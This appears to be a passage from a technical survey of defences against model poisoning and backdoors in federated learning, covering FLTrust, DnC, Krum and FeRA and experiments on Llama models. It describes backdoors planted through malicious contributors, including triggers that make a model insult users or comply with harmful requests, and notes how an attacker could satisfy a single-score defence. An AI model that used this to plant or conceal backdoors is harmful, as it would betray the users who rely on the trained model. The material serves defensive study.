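FLTrust performed best in all three columns. DnC was second against model poisoning, but targeted attacks succeeded against it more than half the time, which suggests that a backdoor does not have to lie along the direction of greatest variation. Krum stopped most targeted attacks but was no better than the plain mean against model poisoning on MNIST.

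Uneven data hurt every defence against model poisoning. FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80 per cent, and the next best defence averaged about 66. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for this case. They also point out that FLTrust's reference data came from the same distribution as the contributors' data, which many servers could not arrange. None of the attacks in their taxonomy was designed specifically to defeat FLTrust. The benchmark did not include language models or LoRA, and the Llama results for DnC show that a defence that ranks well on images may not rank well on language models.

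An attacker who knows about FLTrust has only one score to satisfy. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) criticises FLTrust for this and proposes FeRA, which uses several measures at once. The server runs each contributor's model on 64 reference examples and records its internal representations. FeRA flags contributors whose representations vary unusually little and whose updates closely resemble one another. It also flags contributors with oversized updates. The reasoning is that a backdoor has to produce the same response reliably, which makes the model's behaviour more uniform.

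In tests with nine attacks on six datasets, backdoors worked on about 1.7 per cent of triggered inputs on average when data was uneven. Obioma and colleagues also report that the reference examples do not have to match the contributors' data, which would remove one of FLTrust's main practical difficulties. Their threat model includes adversaries who adapt to the defence, and they argue, plausibly but without proof, that an adversary cannot satisfy all the measures at once without weakening the backdoor.

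### Testing the combined model

The server can test the behaviour of the model that the updates produce instead of judging the updates themselves, which works even under secure aggregation. This is effective when the harm shows up on ordinary prompts. In the Safe-FedLLM experiments with Llama and LMSYS-Chat, two malicious contributors out of ten reduced the share of safe responses from 75.8 to 20.8 per cent. Sending the model a few dozen harmful requests would have exposed this drop.

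Backdoors are harder to catch this way. In one FedGraph experiment, a Llama model trained with FedAvg gave the planted insulting response to 92 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 3 per cent without it. Backdoors meant to make the model comply with harmful requests were easier to notice. In one case the trigger hardly mattered, as the model complied with 48 per cent of triggered requests and 44 per cent of untriggered ones.

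When a test reveals a problem, the server still has to find out which contributors caused it. It can recompute the average without each contributor in turn and repeat the test, which for a hundred contributors means testing a hundred extra models per round. Removing a single update may change the test result too little to measure, and if several contributors sent the same poison, the model may still fail whichever one the server leaves out.
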